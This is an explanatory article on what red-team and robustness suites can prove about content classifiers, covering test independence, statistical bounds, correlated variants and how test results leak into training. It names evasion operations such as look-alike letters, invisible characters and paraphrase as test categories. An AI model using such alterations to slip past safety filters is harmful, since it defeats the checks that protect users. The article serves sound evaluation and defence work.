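# Red-team suites as development evidence: what they can and cannot establish about a classifier

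## What a robustness suite is and what makes a test independent

A classifier is a system that sorts inputs into categories. Platforms and AI companies use classifiers to decide whether a message breaks a content policy, whether a language model's reply is safe to show, whether a person or a machine wrote an essay, and what object a photograph contains. Many classifiers do well on ordinary inputs and badly on altered ones. The alteration may be accidental, as in a blurred photograph, or deliberate, as in a banned word spelled with look-alike letters. Developers therefore also score classifiers on a robustness suite, which is a fixed collection of altered or adversarial inputs. A red-team suite is a robustness suite built from attacks, named after the security practice of having one's own people play the enemy.

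Developers use robustness suites to find and repair weaknesses, and also to show others how robust the finished classifier is. These uses conflict, because a team that has spent months repairing weaknesses found with its suite will tend to score well on that suite. The score then reflects the repairs at least as much as it predicts the classifier's performance on anything else.

### From a score to a label

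A typical classifier gives each input a score, say between 0 and 1, with higher scores for inputs that look more harmful. It labels an input "harmful" if the score is at or above a threshold that its builders choose. Moving the threshold changes the labels but not the scores.

An invented example will serve throughout. A company is building a classifier to flag messages that violate its content policy. Its testers have collected 1,000 unaltered messages, 500 harmful and 500 harmless, and have counted the labels at two possible thresholds:

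| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 480 | 20 | 15 | 485 |
| 0.8 | 430 | 70 | 5 | 495 |

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags. At the lower threshold, the classifier flags 480 of 500 harmful messages (96%) and 15 of 500 harmless ones (3%). Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers the true-positive rate to 86% and the false-positive rate to 1%, so the classifier misses fifty more harmful messages and wrongly flags ten fewer harmless ones. Neither rate means much alone, since a classifier that flags every message has a true-positive rate of 100%. Testers often fix one rate and report the other. For example, *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026), a study of nine detectors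 of AI-written text, reports the share of machine texts that each detector catches when its threshold flags 1% of unaltered human texts.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages make 250,000 pairs; if the harmful message has the higher score in 245,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.98. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that every harmful message scores higher than every harmless one.

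AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it can rise while a deployed classifier gets worse. Shill and Nandi ran machine texts through a paraphrasing program and scored them with Binoculars, a detector that compares how two language models rate a text. The AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935, but the share of machine texts that Binoculars caught at a fixed threshold fell from 74% to 68%.

The threshold also comes from data. Shill and Nandi set theirs on one half of the unaltered human documents and measured the false-positive rate on the other half. The rate was 1.1% in one collection of texts and 0.9% in another, against a target of 1%. They criticise an earlier benchmark, DetectRL, which uses the evaluation data to set a new threshold for each attack. Refitting the threshold this way makes it impossible to tell whether an attack has raised the false-positive rate.

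### Base items, operations and severities

The builder of a suite starts from base items, which are unaltered texts or images with known correct labels. An operation is one defined way of altering a base item, and its severity is the stated strength at which the builder applies it. The suite contains every base item altered by every operation at every severity.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, an image suite that follows this plan. It applies 15 operations from four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts) to the validation images of ImageNet, a large object-recognition dataset. Each operation has five severities, which gives 75 altered versions of every image. The severity varies because the same kind of noise can have a trivial or ruinous effect depending on its strength.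 Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the operation within a single severity, so that, for example, no two images have the same fog.

Text suites work the same way, though many don't grade their alterations by severity. Shill and Nandi drew 2,160 source documents from RAID, a public collection of human and machine texts, and took eleven attacked variants of each. Shortened copies of some documents brought the total to 27,029 texts. The attacks include inserting invisible characters between letters, adding extra spaces, and replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms.

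The company in the invented example applies 10 operations to its 1,000 base messages:

- typing errors
- dropped vowels
- look-alike letters
- invisible characters
- extra spaces
- random capitals
- synonym swaps
- machine paraphrase
- translation into another language and back
- an innocuous sentence placed in front

Applying 10 operations at 5 severities each to 1,000 messages produces 50,000 altered messages. For typing errors, the severities might be errors in 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40% of the words. The total overstates the variety of the tests, because they all come from the same 1,000 messages and ten ideas about how to alter them. Every alteration must also preserve the correct label. If typing errors make a threat unreadable, a classifier that lets it pass has arguably made no mistake.

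A score on such a suite is an average, and Hendrycks and Dietterich write down what it averages over. Let *f* be the classifier, *C* a set of operations and *D* the source of the base items. Corruption robustness is then

E<sub>c∼C</sub> [ P<sub>(x,y)∼D</sub> ( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

The tester draws an operation *c* and a base item *x* with its correct label *y*, applies *c* to *x*, and measures how often the classifier still returns *y*. They contrast this with adversarial robustness, which replaces the average with a minimum. In adversarial testing, the tester looks for the change, within a small limit, that most reduces this particular classifier's accuracy.

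A red-team suite falls between the two. Its items come from attacks, but its score is an average over a fixed list. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and found the same divide among the tools. Red-teaming is usually interactive, with testers trying something, watching the system and trying again. Benchmark-style tools run a ready-made set of prompts built around one threat model (a description of the system, its likely attackers and the harm in question) and report an attack success rate, the share of tests that the system failed. These tools are convenient and can process many tests at once. But a static set may miss what happens over several turns of conversation, and it cannot include a new attack until a developer adds it. It also cannot replace an adaptive attacker, a tester who changes the attack in response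 to how this particular classifier behaves.

### One criterion for independence

Whether a test is independent depends on one thing: could its results have influenced the classifier before the scoring took place?

A development suite is one whose results influenced some decision about the classifier. The team may have trained on the suite's items, collected more training examples of a kind that failed, chosen one version over another, moved the threshold, or stopped work when the score looked good enough. A held-out test is one that the developers made or set aside themselves and did not use for any such decision before scoring the classifier on it. An external test is one that people outside the development team design and run, using material the team has not seen.

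A test is independent of a classifier if the builders did not use it during development. Its size and difficulty do not matter, and authorship alone does not determine independence. Builders can write a good held-out test if they leave it unused until the end, and a suite written by outsiders becomes a development suite once the builders tune to it. A test can also be independent of one version of a classifier but not the next. If the team reads the failures on a held-out test and changes the classifier in response, that test becomes a development suite for the new version.

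Hendrycks and Dietterich set a rule of this kind for ImageNet-C. They intended the benchmark to measure performance on novel corruptions, so they ask researchers not to train networks on its corruptions and to say clearly if they did. They allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise. The rule covers only training, so a researcher who trains twenty networks on permitted data and keeps the one with the best ImageNet-C score has obeyed it but still used ImageNet-C as a development suite.

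A test that played no part in decisions about a classifier can still be connected to the data that shaped it. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) object to researchers splitting one dataset at random and calling the halves independent. The halves share no patients, but they come from the same source. Shill and Nandi used this type of split for their thresholds. It gives a fair check on the false-positive rate among similar writers but no information about different ones.

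### Google's four kinds of evaluation

Google divides its safety tests in much the same way. The tests are mostly of language models, but the same logic applies to a classifier. The division appeared in the technical report *Gemini* (2023), and Google's *Evaluate model and system for safety*, a guide for outside developers, repeats it with small changes.

| Kind | Who runs it | What goes back to the developers |
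|---|---|---|
| Development evaluations | Model developers, throughout training and fine-tuning | Results, version by version |
| Assurance evaluations | A group outside the development team, usually at milestones | High-level findings only |
| Red teaming | Specialist teams, in a less structured way | The weaknesses they discover |
| External evaluations | Independent experts, who can design their own tests | Limitations of the model; sometimes the test material too |

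Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, explain why Google DeepMind separated assurance from development. Development evaluations guide improvement, and developers may run them as often as they like. Assurance evaluations inform the decision whether to release a model, and they use prompts that the development team cannot access. According to Weidinger and colleagues, this separation addresses data contamination, where test material gets into training data, and Goodhart's law, where a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

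*Gemini* describes its assurance datasets as "strictly held out", while the guide describes such datasets as "strictly managed". The second phrase is looser, since a company can manage data strictly and still let some developers see it. The guide does ask developers to make sure that test data play no part in training "of the model or other classifiers". The mention of other classifiers matters for safety filters, because a team may keep its test prompts out of the chatbot's training data and forget that it used them to train the filter in front of it.

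Even high-level findings give developers a little information about the test. In the assurance evaluations reported in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a later technical report, the rate of policy violations was relatively higher for image inputs than for other kinds of input. A developer who learns this can work on images without having seen a test prompt. One such hint will hardly spoil a test, but a long series of them could if many versions are scored on the same prompts. Google does update its assurance prompts, though *Gemini 2.5* acknowledges that this makes strict comparison between model families difficult.

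Red teaming counts as part of development whenever its findings are used to fix the model, even if the red team works in another department. For *Gemini 2.5*, Google used some language models to attack the model under test and others to judge its responses, which produced thousands of informative examples an hour. Google used the failures to improve both its evaluations and its training data. This process found dangerous content in 43.5% of responses from Gemini 1.5 Pro and 24.3% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers do not work from a fixed list, so the drop reflects more than memorised answers. But this type of attacker's successes went into training, so a different type might find less improvement.

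A test is external when the testers devise their own methods, as the external testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro did. But they worked on an early preview and afterwards handed over their prompts and the model's responses, so that material was no longer external. In a recent pilot by Google DeepMind (2026), Google could not see the evaluator's prompts, and the evaluator could not see the model's weights.

Readers outside the company mostly get numbers from the least independent kind of test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) puts its table of safety scores under the heading "Training and Development Evaluation Results" and reports human red teaming in words. A later card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, uses the same heading. To Google's credit, the label is accurate, and readers who know the difference between development tests and independent ones can tell what the figures are.

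### Apparent robustness and optimism

Medical statisticians have long had names for the gap between a score on familiar data and a score on new data. Collins and colleagues define apparent performance as a model's performance on the same data that its builders used to develop it. It is usually too high, and they call the excess optimism. Carried over to suites, apparent robustness is the score on the development suite, and

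optimism = apparent robustness − expected score on new material of the kind the claim is about

Collins and colleagues show how large the excess can get. They used the records of 20,207 injured patients from a clinical trial to build models that predict death in hospital within 28 days. Four of the 14 predictors were clinical, such as age and blood pressure, and the other ten were noise. They drew 500 samples of each size, from 200 to 10,000 patients, fitted a model to each sample and scored it on that same sample. A model built on all the records had an AUROC of 0.815. In the small samples, the apparent AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and averaged well above 0.815. In the very large samples, the excess almost disappeared.

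A larger sample helps less here than in the medical example, where the added patients came from the population the model was for. A company that adds another 10,000 base messages to its suite reduces the optimism that comes from the peculiarities of particular messages, but the suite still has only ten operations. If the company's engineers have fitted the classifier to those ten, the extra messages will not reveal it.

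Collins and colleagues also describe a way to estimate optimism without new data. The statistician draws many resamples from the original data and repeats every model-building step on each. The statistician then averages the differences between each resulting model's score on its own resample and its score on the original data, and subtracts that average from the apparent performance. This works when a program can rerun all the building steps. It is hard to see how to apply it when one of the steps was an engineer reading through the failures and deciding that the training data needed more misspelled threats.

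Optimism depends on what the builders want to claim, because its definition ends with the words "of the kind the claim is about". Suppose the invented classifier gets 95% on its development suite, would get 93% on new messages altered by the same ten operations, and would get 84% on new messages altered in ways nobody on the team had thought of. The optimism is 2 points if the claim is about the ten operations and 11 points if it is about alterations the team hadn't thought of. In practice the builders know only the 95%. They ran the finished classifier on the suite's 50,000 altered messages, at the threshold they mean to use, and it labeled 47,500 correctly. They had the suite throughout development. What can they justifiably claim about the classifier?

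## What failures and passes on a suite can show

The company can be certain that its classifier labels 47,500 of these 50,000 messages correctly at this threshold. Suppose the 2,500 errors are 1,500 missed harmful messages and 1,000 wrongly flagged harmless ones. The true-positive rate is then 94% and the false-positive rate 4%. If the classifier gives a message the same score every time, repeating the run will give the same figures, so the figures have no margin of error for these messages.

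The platform's users will also send messages that aren't in the suite. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of statistical guidance from the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). Generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error because a benchmark includes only a selection of those questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The company needs assumptions to draw conclusions about other messages from its 94% result on the suite, and it needs far fewer for the failures than for the passes.

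### Failures

A reproduced failure proves a weakness, whatever the history of the suite. If a tester writes a bomb threat in look-alike letters and the classifier lets it through twice, the classifier has a weakness no matter who wrote the message or whether the engineers had seen it. The weakness is more serious if they had trained the classifier on that message.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures evidence by its likelihood ratio, the probability of a result if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Kaur writes about language models that produce harmful output. For a classifier, the corresponding event is a missed detection, so the harm rate becomes the miss rate, the share of harmful messages that the classifier fails to flag.

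One hypothesis is that some threats written in look-alike letters get past the classifier, and the rival hypothesis is that none do. A reproduced miss favors the first hypothesis with a likelihood ratio of 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the testers would report a miss if there were none. If ε is 1%, the odds of the first hypothesis rise a hundredfold. A clean run has a likelihood ratio close to 1 if the weakness is rare enough, because a classifier with a very rare weakness would probably pass too.

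A false report about a classifier most likely comes from a wrong label. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four language datasets down to the examples that were hard for a chosen model. The filter kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators had disagreed. A red team that looks for misses will likewise collect borderline messages, so a second person should confirm that each missed message is still harmful and readable.

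A collection of failures also doesn't show how common failures are. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, discusses test sets whose writers look for examples that a particular system gets wrong. If a system makes any errors, a patient writer can build a set on which it scores zero. Two hundred successful attacks might come from 300 attempts, a miss rate of about 67%, or from 300,000, a miss rate of about 0.07%.

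### Passes

A pass supports a general claim only if the testers drew the items independently of the classifier and the items resemble the inputs the claim covers.

An extreme case shows why independence matters. If the engineers stored the suite's 25,000 harmful variants in a list and had the classifier flag anything on it, the true-positive rate on the suite would rise to 100%, but performance on all other messages would stay the same. Few engineers would do this deliberately, but a large model trained on the suite's failures can memorise some of them.

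For a clean result to limit the miss rate in deployment, the suite must also resemble the deployment inputs. Suppose the classifier misses every threat written in Welsh, and an outside tester's suite has no Welsh in it. A clean result on that suite puts no limit on the miss rate of a platform where most threats are in Welsh. Kaur argues more generally that without some assumption linking the test inputs to the deployment inputs, zero failures on the test put no upper bound on failures in deployment.

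Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful prompts, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. By a measure of shared wording, the average similarity was 0.18 among benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real requests. However, the real requests came from ordinary use, and real attacks might look much more like the benchmarks. She knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

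### What the team can learn from its own suite

Much of what engineers need to know during development is how the classifier handles the specific messages in the suite. When they fix a fault, they can keep the messages that exposed it and rerun them on every later version. If the classifier still catches them, the fault hasn't returned. The rerun doesn't show whether the fix works on similar messages, since a classifier retrained on "k1ll" may still miss "ki11".

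The engineers should also rerun the messages that the classifier already handled correctly, because an update can improve the overall score and still make the classifier fail on some of these. Researchers call these new failures negative flips. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) reports them across the tasks of GLUE, a standard set of language tests. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) reports them in newer systems, using open language models. On one set of programming problems, the older versions had solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each updated version failed between 10 and 17 of those its predecessor had solved.

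Some flips have nothing to do with the intended change. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports a negative flip rate of at least 1.55% even when the researchers changed only the random seed for training. A team that retrains its classifier to catch misspelled threats should therefore expect the new version to miss a few messages that the old one caught.

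A suite can also show that one version beats another on the same items. Suppose the team takes one altered copy of each of its 500 harmful messages and runs an old and a new version on them:

| | New version catches | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version catches** | 440 | 10 |
| **Old version misses** | 25 | 25 |

The old version catches 450 messages (90%) and the new one 465 (93%). The 465 messages on which the versions agree don't help to separate them, which leaves the 35 on which they disagree. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other. McNemar's test measures how far the split of 25 to 10 departs from an even one:

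z = (25 − 10) / √(25 + 10) = 2.54

A gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about 1.1% of the time. If the team ignored the pairing and treated the results as two separate samples of 500, the figure would be about 9%, and the team might wrongly conclude that the improvement was noise. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that two models tend to score low on the same questions, and that subtracting their scores question by question removes this shared variation. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) also prefers McNemar's test to a comparison of two proportions, following an earlier study by Dietterich.

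Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios. With the formula above, the false-alarm rate sometimes exceeded the nominal 5%, but never 5.4%. The "exact" version was so conservative that it often missed real differences. They recommend a compromise called the mid-*p* test, which stayed within 5% in every scenario. For the table above, the exact version gives a p-value of 1.7% and the mid-*p* version 1.1%.

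These p-values are valid only if the team planned a single comparison. Twenty versions make 190 pairs, and if all twenty were equally good, about nine pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for every pair, not just those the user chooses to report.

The choice of items can also favour the new version. If the red team built its suite from messages that the old version missed, the old version scores zero and the new one cannot score lower. Even the old classifier retrained with a different seed would probably catch some of them. Phang and colleagues tested 18 models on examples filtered using different models. The ranking changed with the model used for filtering, and models that shared a base with it did especially badly. A fair comparison needs messages chosen without regard to which version fails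 on them.

### What a clean result is worth

An independent test permits stronger claims. Suppose an outside tester draws 520 harmful messages at random from the kind that the company's claim is about and alters each one once. The classifier catches them all. (AdvBench has 520 prompts, so Kaur uses this number in her examples.)

If the true miss rate is *p*, the probability of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this probability falls to 5%. For 520 trials, the bound is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/520</sup>, or 0.57%, about one message in 174. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. The company can say, with 95% confidence, that its classifier misses at most 0.57% of such messages.

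The likelihood ratio shows how strongly the same result favours a better classifier over a worse one. Let the worse classifier have miss rate *p*<sub>u</sub> and the better one *p*<sub>s</sub>. For a clean result,

Λ<sub>0</sub> = [(1 − *p*<sub>u</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>s</sub>)]<sup>*n*</sup>

With miss rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ<sub>0</sub> is 0.073, so the clean result divides the odds on the worse classifier by almost 14. With miss rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ<sub>0</sub> is 0.77, which hardly changes the odds, because the worse classifier would produce a clean result 59% of the time and the better one 77% of the time.

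Kaur rearranges the formula to find how many trials a clean result requires. In each column below, the worse classifier has the stated miss rate and the better one has half that rate.

| What the clean result should achieve | Trials at a miss rate of 1% | Trials at a miss rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds on the worse classifier | 138 | 13,862 |
| Give the worse classifier less than a 5% chance of coming through clean | 299 | 29,956 |
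| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 92,097 |

How far the odds should fall depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If releasing the worse classifier would do a hundred times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, they must fall a hundredfold. That takes 915 messages for a weakness that affects 1% of harmful messages and about 92,000 for one that affects 0.01%. A company can collect 915 messages, but 92,000 independent examples may not exist for rare and very serious kinds of message.

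Comparing two classifiers takes more trials than bounding the miss rate of one. Kaur calculates that, with separate samples, a tester needs 3,679 trials per classifier to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 1% to 0.5%. Running both classifiers on the same messages should reduce that number, for the reason Miller gives.

A failure proves that a weakness exists, but it isn't always stronger evidence than a clean sheet about how large the miss rate is. Kaur finds the rate at which a clean sheet and a single failure carry equal weight. If *r* is the better classifier's miss rate divided by the worse one's, the crossing point is approximately

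*p*<sup>×</sup> = ln(1/*r*) / [2*n*(1 − *r*)]

With 520 trials and *r* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.133%. When the worse classifier's miss rate is below that, one miss in the 520 trials changes the odds more than zero misses would. At a miss rate of 0.1%, for example, one miss multiplies the odds that the classifier is the worse one by 1.54, and zero misses would divide them by 1.3.

Above the crossing point, a result with no misses is the stronger evidence. At 1%, it divides the odds that the classifier is the worse one by almost 14, and a single miss divides them by about 7. On average, the worse classifier would miss about five of the 520 messages and the better one between two and three, so a single miss is a good result. It proves that the classifier has a weakness, but it is also evidence that the weakness is less common than the company feared.

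### Fifty variants of one message

All of these calculations assume independent trials, but the variants in a robustness suite are not independent. The company's 25,000 harmful variants come from only 500 harmful messages, with fifty variants of each. A classifier that recognises a threat in plain spelling will probably recognise many of the altered copies, and one that misses the threat in plain spelling will probably miss most of them.

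Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of items in each group and ρ is the intraclass correlation. If ρ is 0, results for two variants of the same message are no more alike than results for variants of different messages. If ρ is 1, the classifier catches either all the variants of a message or none of them. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

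With fifty variants per message and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 25,000 variants count as about 1,600 independent messages. The margin of error around 94% grows by a factor of √15.7, or about four, from ±0.3 to ±1.2 percentage points.

Adding more variants would hardly help. Ten variants per message would already have counted as about 1,350 independent messages, and no number of variants could count as more than 500/0.3, or about 1,667. New base messages would raise that limit, but the suite would still have only ten operations.

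The value of 0.3 is invented, but similar correlations occur in practice. Miller reports results for a mathematics test with the same 250 questions in each of ten languages. The standard error was 0.86 points when he treated all 2,500 items as independent and 1.62 points when he grouped the translations. The ratio of these two standard errors corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28.

Other tests give very different values. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a ρ of about 0.74 for mathematics problems made from one template and about 0.04 for programming tasks from one code repository. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a ρ of about 0.9. Its questions count as only about 130 independent ones. Applied to the company's suite, these values give:

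| Items that share a source | ρ | Effective size of 25,000 variants |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks from one repository (Qiu) | 0.04 | 8,400 |
| Translations of one question (Miller) | 0.28 | 1,700 |
| Problems from one template (Qiu) | 0.74 | 670 |
| Questions from one rule (*DiagnosticIQ*) | 0.90 | 550 |

The company should therefore estimate ρ from its own results. Qiu recommends using at least 15 source items that are not in the test. The estimate applies to one system on one benchmark, so a new classifier may need its own.

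The correction works fairly well. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 mathematics problems from ten templates and calculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval each time. The intervals contained the right value only 51% of the time. In a similar check on material not used to estimate ρ, widening the intervals by the square root of the design effect raised that figure to at least 93%. The correction was less reliable for a score that counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

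When a classifier misses nothing, Kaur warns against using the effective sample size in the formula for the exact upper bound, which is meant for a whole number of independent trials. She recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation. A cruder but safe alternative is to count base messages. Suppose an outside tester's 500 harmful messages each have fifty variants and the classifier catches every variant. Treating the variants as 25,000 independent trials would give an upper bound of 0.012%. Counting a message as failed if any of its variants gets through gives zero failures in 500 and an upper bound of 0.6%, fifty times higher.

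Comparisons between versions also need a correction. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* compared patients' answers with those of their relatives. Because each pair answered several questions, the researchers used a form of McNemar's test that treats the pair, rather than the individual question, as the unit of analysis.

The same adjustment can change the conclusion about a classifier. Suppose an updated version newly passes ten variants of each of 30 messages, newly fails ten variants of each of 18 others, and matches the old version everywhere else. The ordinary test compares 300 gains with 180 losses, a split that would arise by chance less than once in ten million times. The adjusted test compares 30 messages with 18, a split that would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

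### An adaptive campaign is one trial

Kaur counts an adaptive attacker's whole campaign as one trial, because the attempts are neither independent of one another nor drawn from the same distribution. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each designed in light of what the classifier did with the last, and none gets through, a company should by her count report zero failures in one trial, not 100. A second trial needs a new start, with a different attacker or random seed and nothing carried over from the first. She therefore asks testers, in her reporting template, to name their unit of trial.

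One campaign can still be strong evidence. What matters is how much more often the attacker succeeds against weak classifiers than against strong ones. If *q*<sub>1</sub> is the probability that a campaign breaks a weak classifier and *q*<sub>0</sub> the probability that it breaks a strong one, a failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of

(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)

In one of Kaur's illustrations, the attacker breaks 90% of weak classifiers and 10% of strong ones, so a single failed campaign divides the odds that a classifier is weak by nine. With a fixed set of prompts, if a weak classifier missed 0.1% of them and a strong one missed 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 trials without a miss to shift the odds as much.

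An attacker who breaks 90% of the classifiers that are good enough and 90% of those that are not provides no evidence by failing, since failure is equally likely in either case. A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to show that a red team is a useful test. The company also needs to know how often the same attackers break classifiers that are good enough. Kaur suggests measuring *q*<sub>1</sub> on a system with a known weakness, but she concedes that *q*<sub>0</sub> is harder to estimate.

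### Why the bounds fail on a tuned suite

Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that her bound for zero failures dates from 1983. She assumed the harm rates in her examples because published estimates are scarce, and her figures for adaptive campaigns are only illustrative. Her sample sizes depend on trials being approximately independent, and she leaves open whether adaptive testing could find rare harms with less effort than her formulas imply.

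A development suite violates a more basic assumption, that the classifier was not adjusted to pass the messages it is tested on. Suppose the company's engineers start with 520 messages and find that the classifier misses 12. They add those messages and similar ones to the training data, retrain, and repeat until it misses none. This procedure would end with no misses whether the miss rate on other messages was 0.1% or 5%. Because the result is about equally probable under both hypotheses, its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it provides almost no evidence about which is true. The upper bound of 0.57% is invalid for the same reason. It is calculated from the probability that a classifier with a given miss rate would miss none of 520 new messages by chance, but the engineers retrained this classifier until it missed none of these.

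Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) state in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a confidence interval for a classifier's accuracy is valid because the classifier is independent of the test data. This reasoning does not apply to a development suite, because no classifier is independent of the suite used to develop it.

They also show that the damage depends on how much the developers learn from the test. If what they learned fits into *k* yes-or-no answers, the test could have led them to at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> different classifiers. A bound has to be much looser to hold for all of them at once. Suppose the engineers had learned only whether each of ten earlier versions passed or failed the 520-message test as a whole. There would be 1,024 possible sequences of answers, and the upper bound after a clean result would rise from 0.57% to 1.9%.

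Engineers who repair individual failures learn far more than that, because they read the messages as well as the results. If they had seen only which of the 520 messages a single version caught and which it missed, they would have had 520 yes-or-no answers, and the upper bound would be 50%.

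## Tracing how the suite was used, and how reuse raises the score

Engineers could learn at most 520 yes-or-no answers from one run of such a test. The project's history shows what they actually learned and what they did with it. Most companies already keep that history scattered across lists of training data, experiment logs, code changes and messages between colleagues, and a use record brings these together.

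### The use record

For each suite, the team lists every run, with its date, the version it scored, who saw the results and how much they saw (one overall score, a score for each operation, or the messages themselves). Beside each run, the team writes any decision that followed. It then gives the suite one of four grades:

- trained on: the suite's messages, or examples made to resemble them, went into the training data
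- tuned on: the results influenced some other choice about the classifier
- seen: someone who made choices about the classifier saw the messages, the results or a description of them, but the team knows of no choice that changed
- unseen: nobody who made choices about the classifier saw any of these

The record for the company's suite of 50,000 altered messages might contain these entries:

| Decision | What the engineers did | Grade |
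|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Added 300 missed messages to the training data | Trained on |
| Augmentation (random alterations of training messages) | Added look-alike letters, the operation with the worst score | Trained on |
| Architecture | Compared two underlying language models on the suite and kept the better one | Tuned on |
| Checkpoint | Saved 50 versions during training and kept the one with the best score | Tuned on |
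| Threshold | Lowered it after reading the misses | Tuned on |
| Dropped operations | Removed an eleventh operation, reversed words, which the classifier nearly always missed | Tuned on |
| Stopping date | Stopped work when the score reached 95% | Tuned on |

A suite's heaviest use determines its grade, so this suite counts as trained on. Dropping reversed words raised the score without any change to the classifier, and readers of the score should know that. The engineers may have had a good reason to drop them, since few people write threats backwards.

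A suite that the team trained or tuned on is a development suite. A suite graded "seen" is harder to classify, because people are bad at recognizing what influenced them. An engineer who skimmed the failures in March may be influenced by them when choosing training data in May without remembering them. It is safer to treat a seen suite as a development suite unless the record shows that the team made every choice before first looking at it.

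The grade also carries over from one version to the next. If version 12 was trained on the suite's failures and version 13 starts from version 12's weights, the suite also counts as trained on for version 13, even if the engineers have since deleted those messages from the training data.

### Indirect routes into the training data

Suppose a red-teamer reports that the classifier misses threats phrased as recipes. A colleague summarises the report, an engineer turns the summary into a prompt, and a language model writes 2,000 recipe-style threats for the next round of training. A search of the training data for copies of the suite's messages would find nothing, but the classifier is still being trained on the suite indirectly, because the suite's results determined what the language model wrote.

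The technical report on Amazon's Nova models (Amazon, 2025) describes several ways that test results influenced development. Amazon built internal safety benchmarks and kept updating them based on evaluations and red teaming. When either exposed a weak area, the developers collected semantically similar examples for later rounds of training. The failure patterns from each round of red teaming guided the next stage of development. Amazon also changed the models during development in response to feedback from outside testers. One of them, ActiveFence, wrote more than 9,700 adversarial prompts.

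Amazon says the updates kept the benchmarks "evergreen" and avoided overfitting (fitting a model to the peculiarities of particular data). Updating helps because a model can't have memorised a prompt written after its training. But prompts from successful attacks on the current model are a biased sample for that model, and its successor may have trained on similar ones. For later versions, the internal benchmarks belong under "trained on", and the outside testers' prompts belong at least under "tuned on". Nova also has moderation models that screen its inputs and outputs, partly so that Amazon can respond faster to new threats. A use record for Nova would need separate entries for those classifiers.

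Even a short description of a test can raise a classifier's score if it is used to write the training data. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, studied activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the internal activity of a language model. The probes had to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, or replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations from either a general prompt, which defined the concept and gave one example, or a detailed prompt, which added a paragraph on the kinds of conversation in the evaluation sets.

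With 590 training conversations, that paragraph raised the instruction probe's AUROC by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four writers and by 0.03 for the fourth. It raised the harm probe's AUROC by at most 0.03. In another experiment, Claude Opus 5 read the files of six evaluation sets and wrote five prompts for each, and another model wrote training conversations from those prompts. On each set, the best prompt matched or beat every earlier source of generated training data.

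Checkervarty gave the writers this information to imitate a developer who can describe the traffic a probe will monitor. If the description is accurate, the gain is real for that traffic, but it doesn't show how well the probe performs on traffic the description leaves out.

### Measuring gains outside the loop

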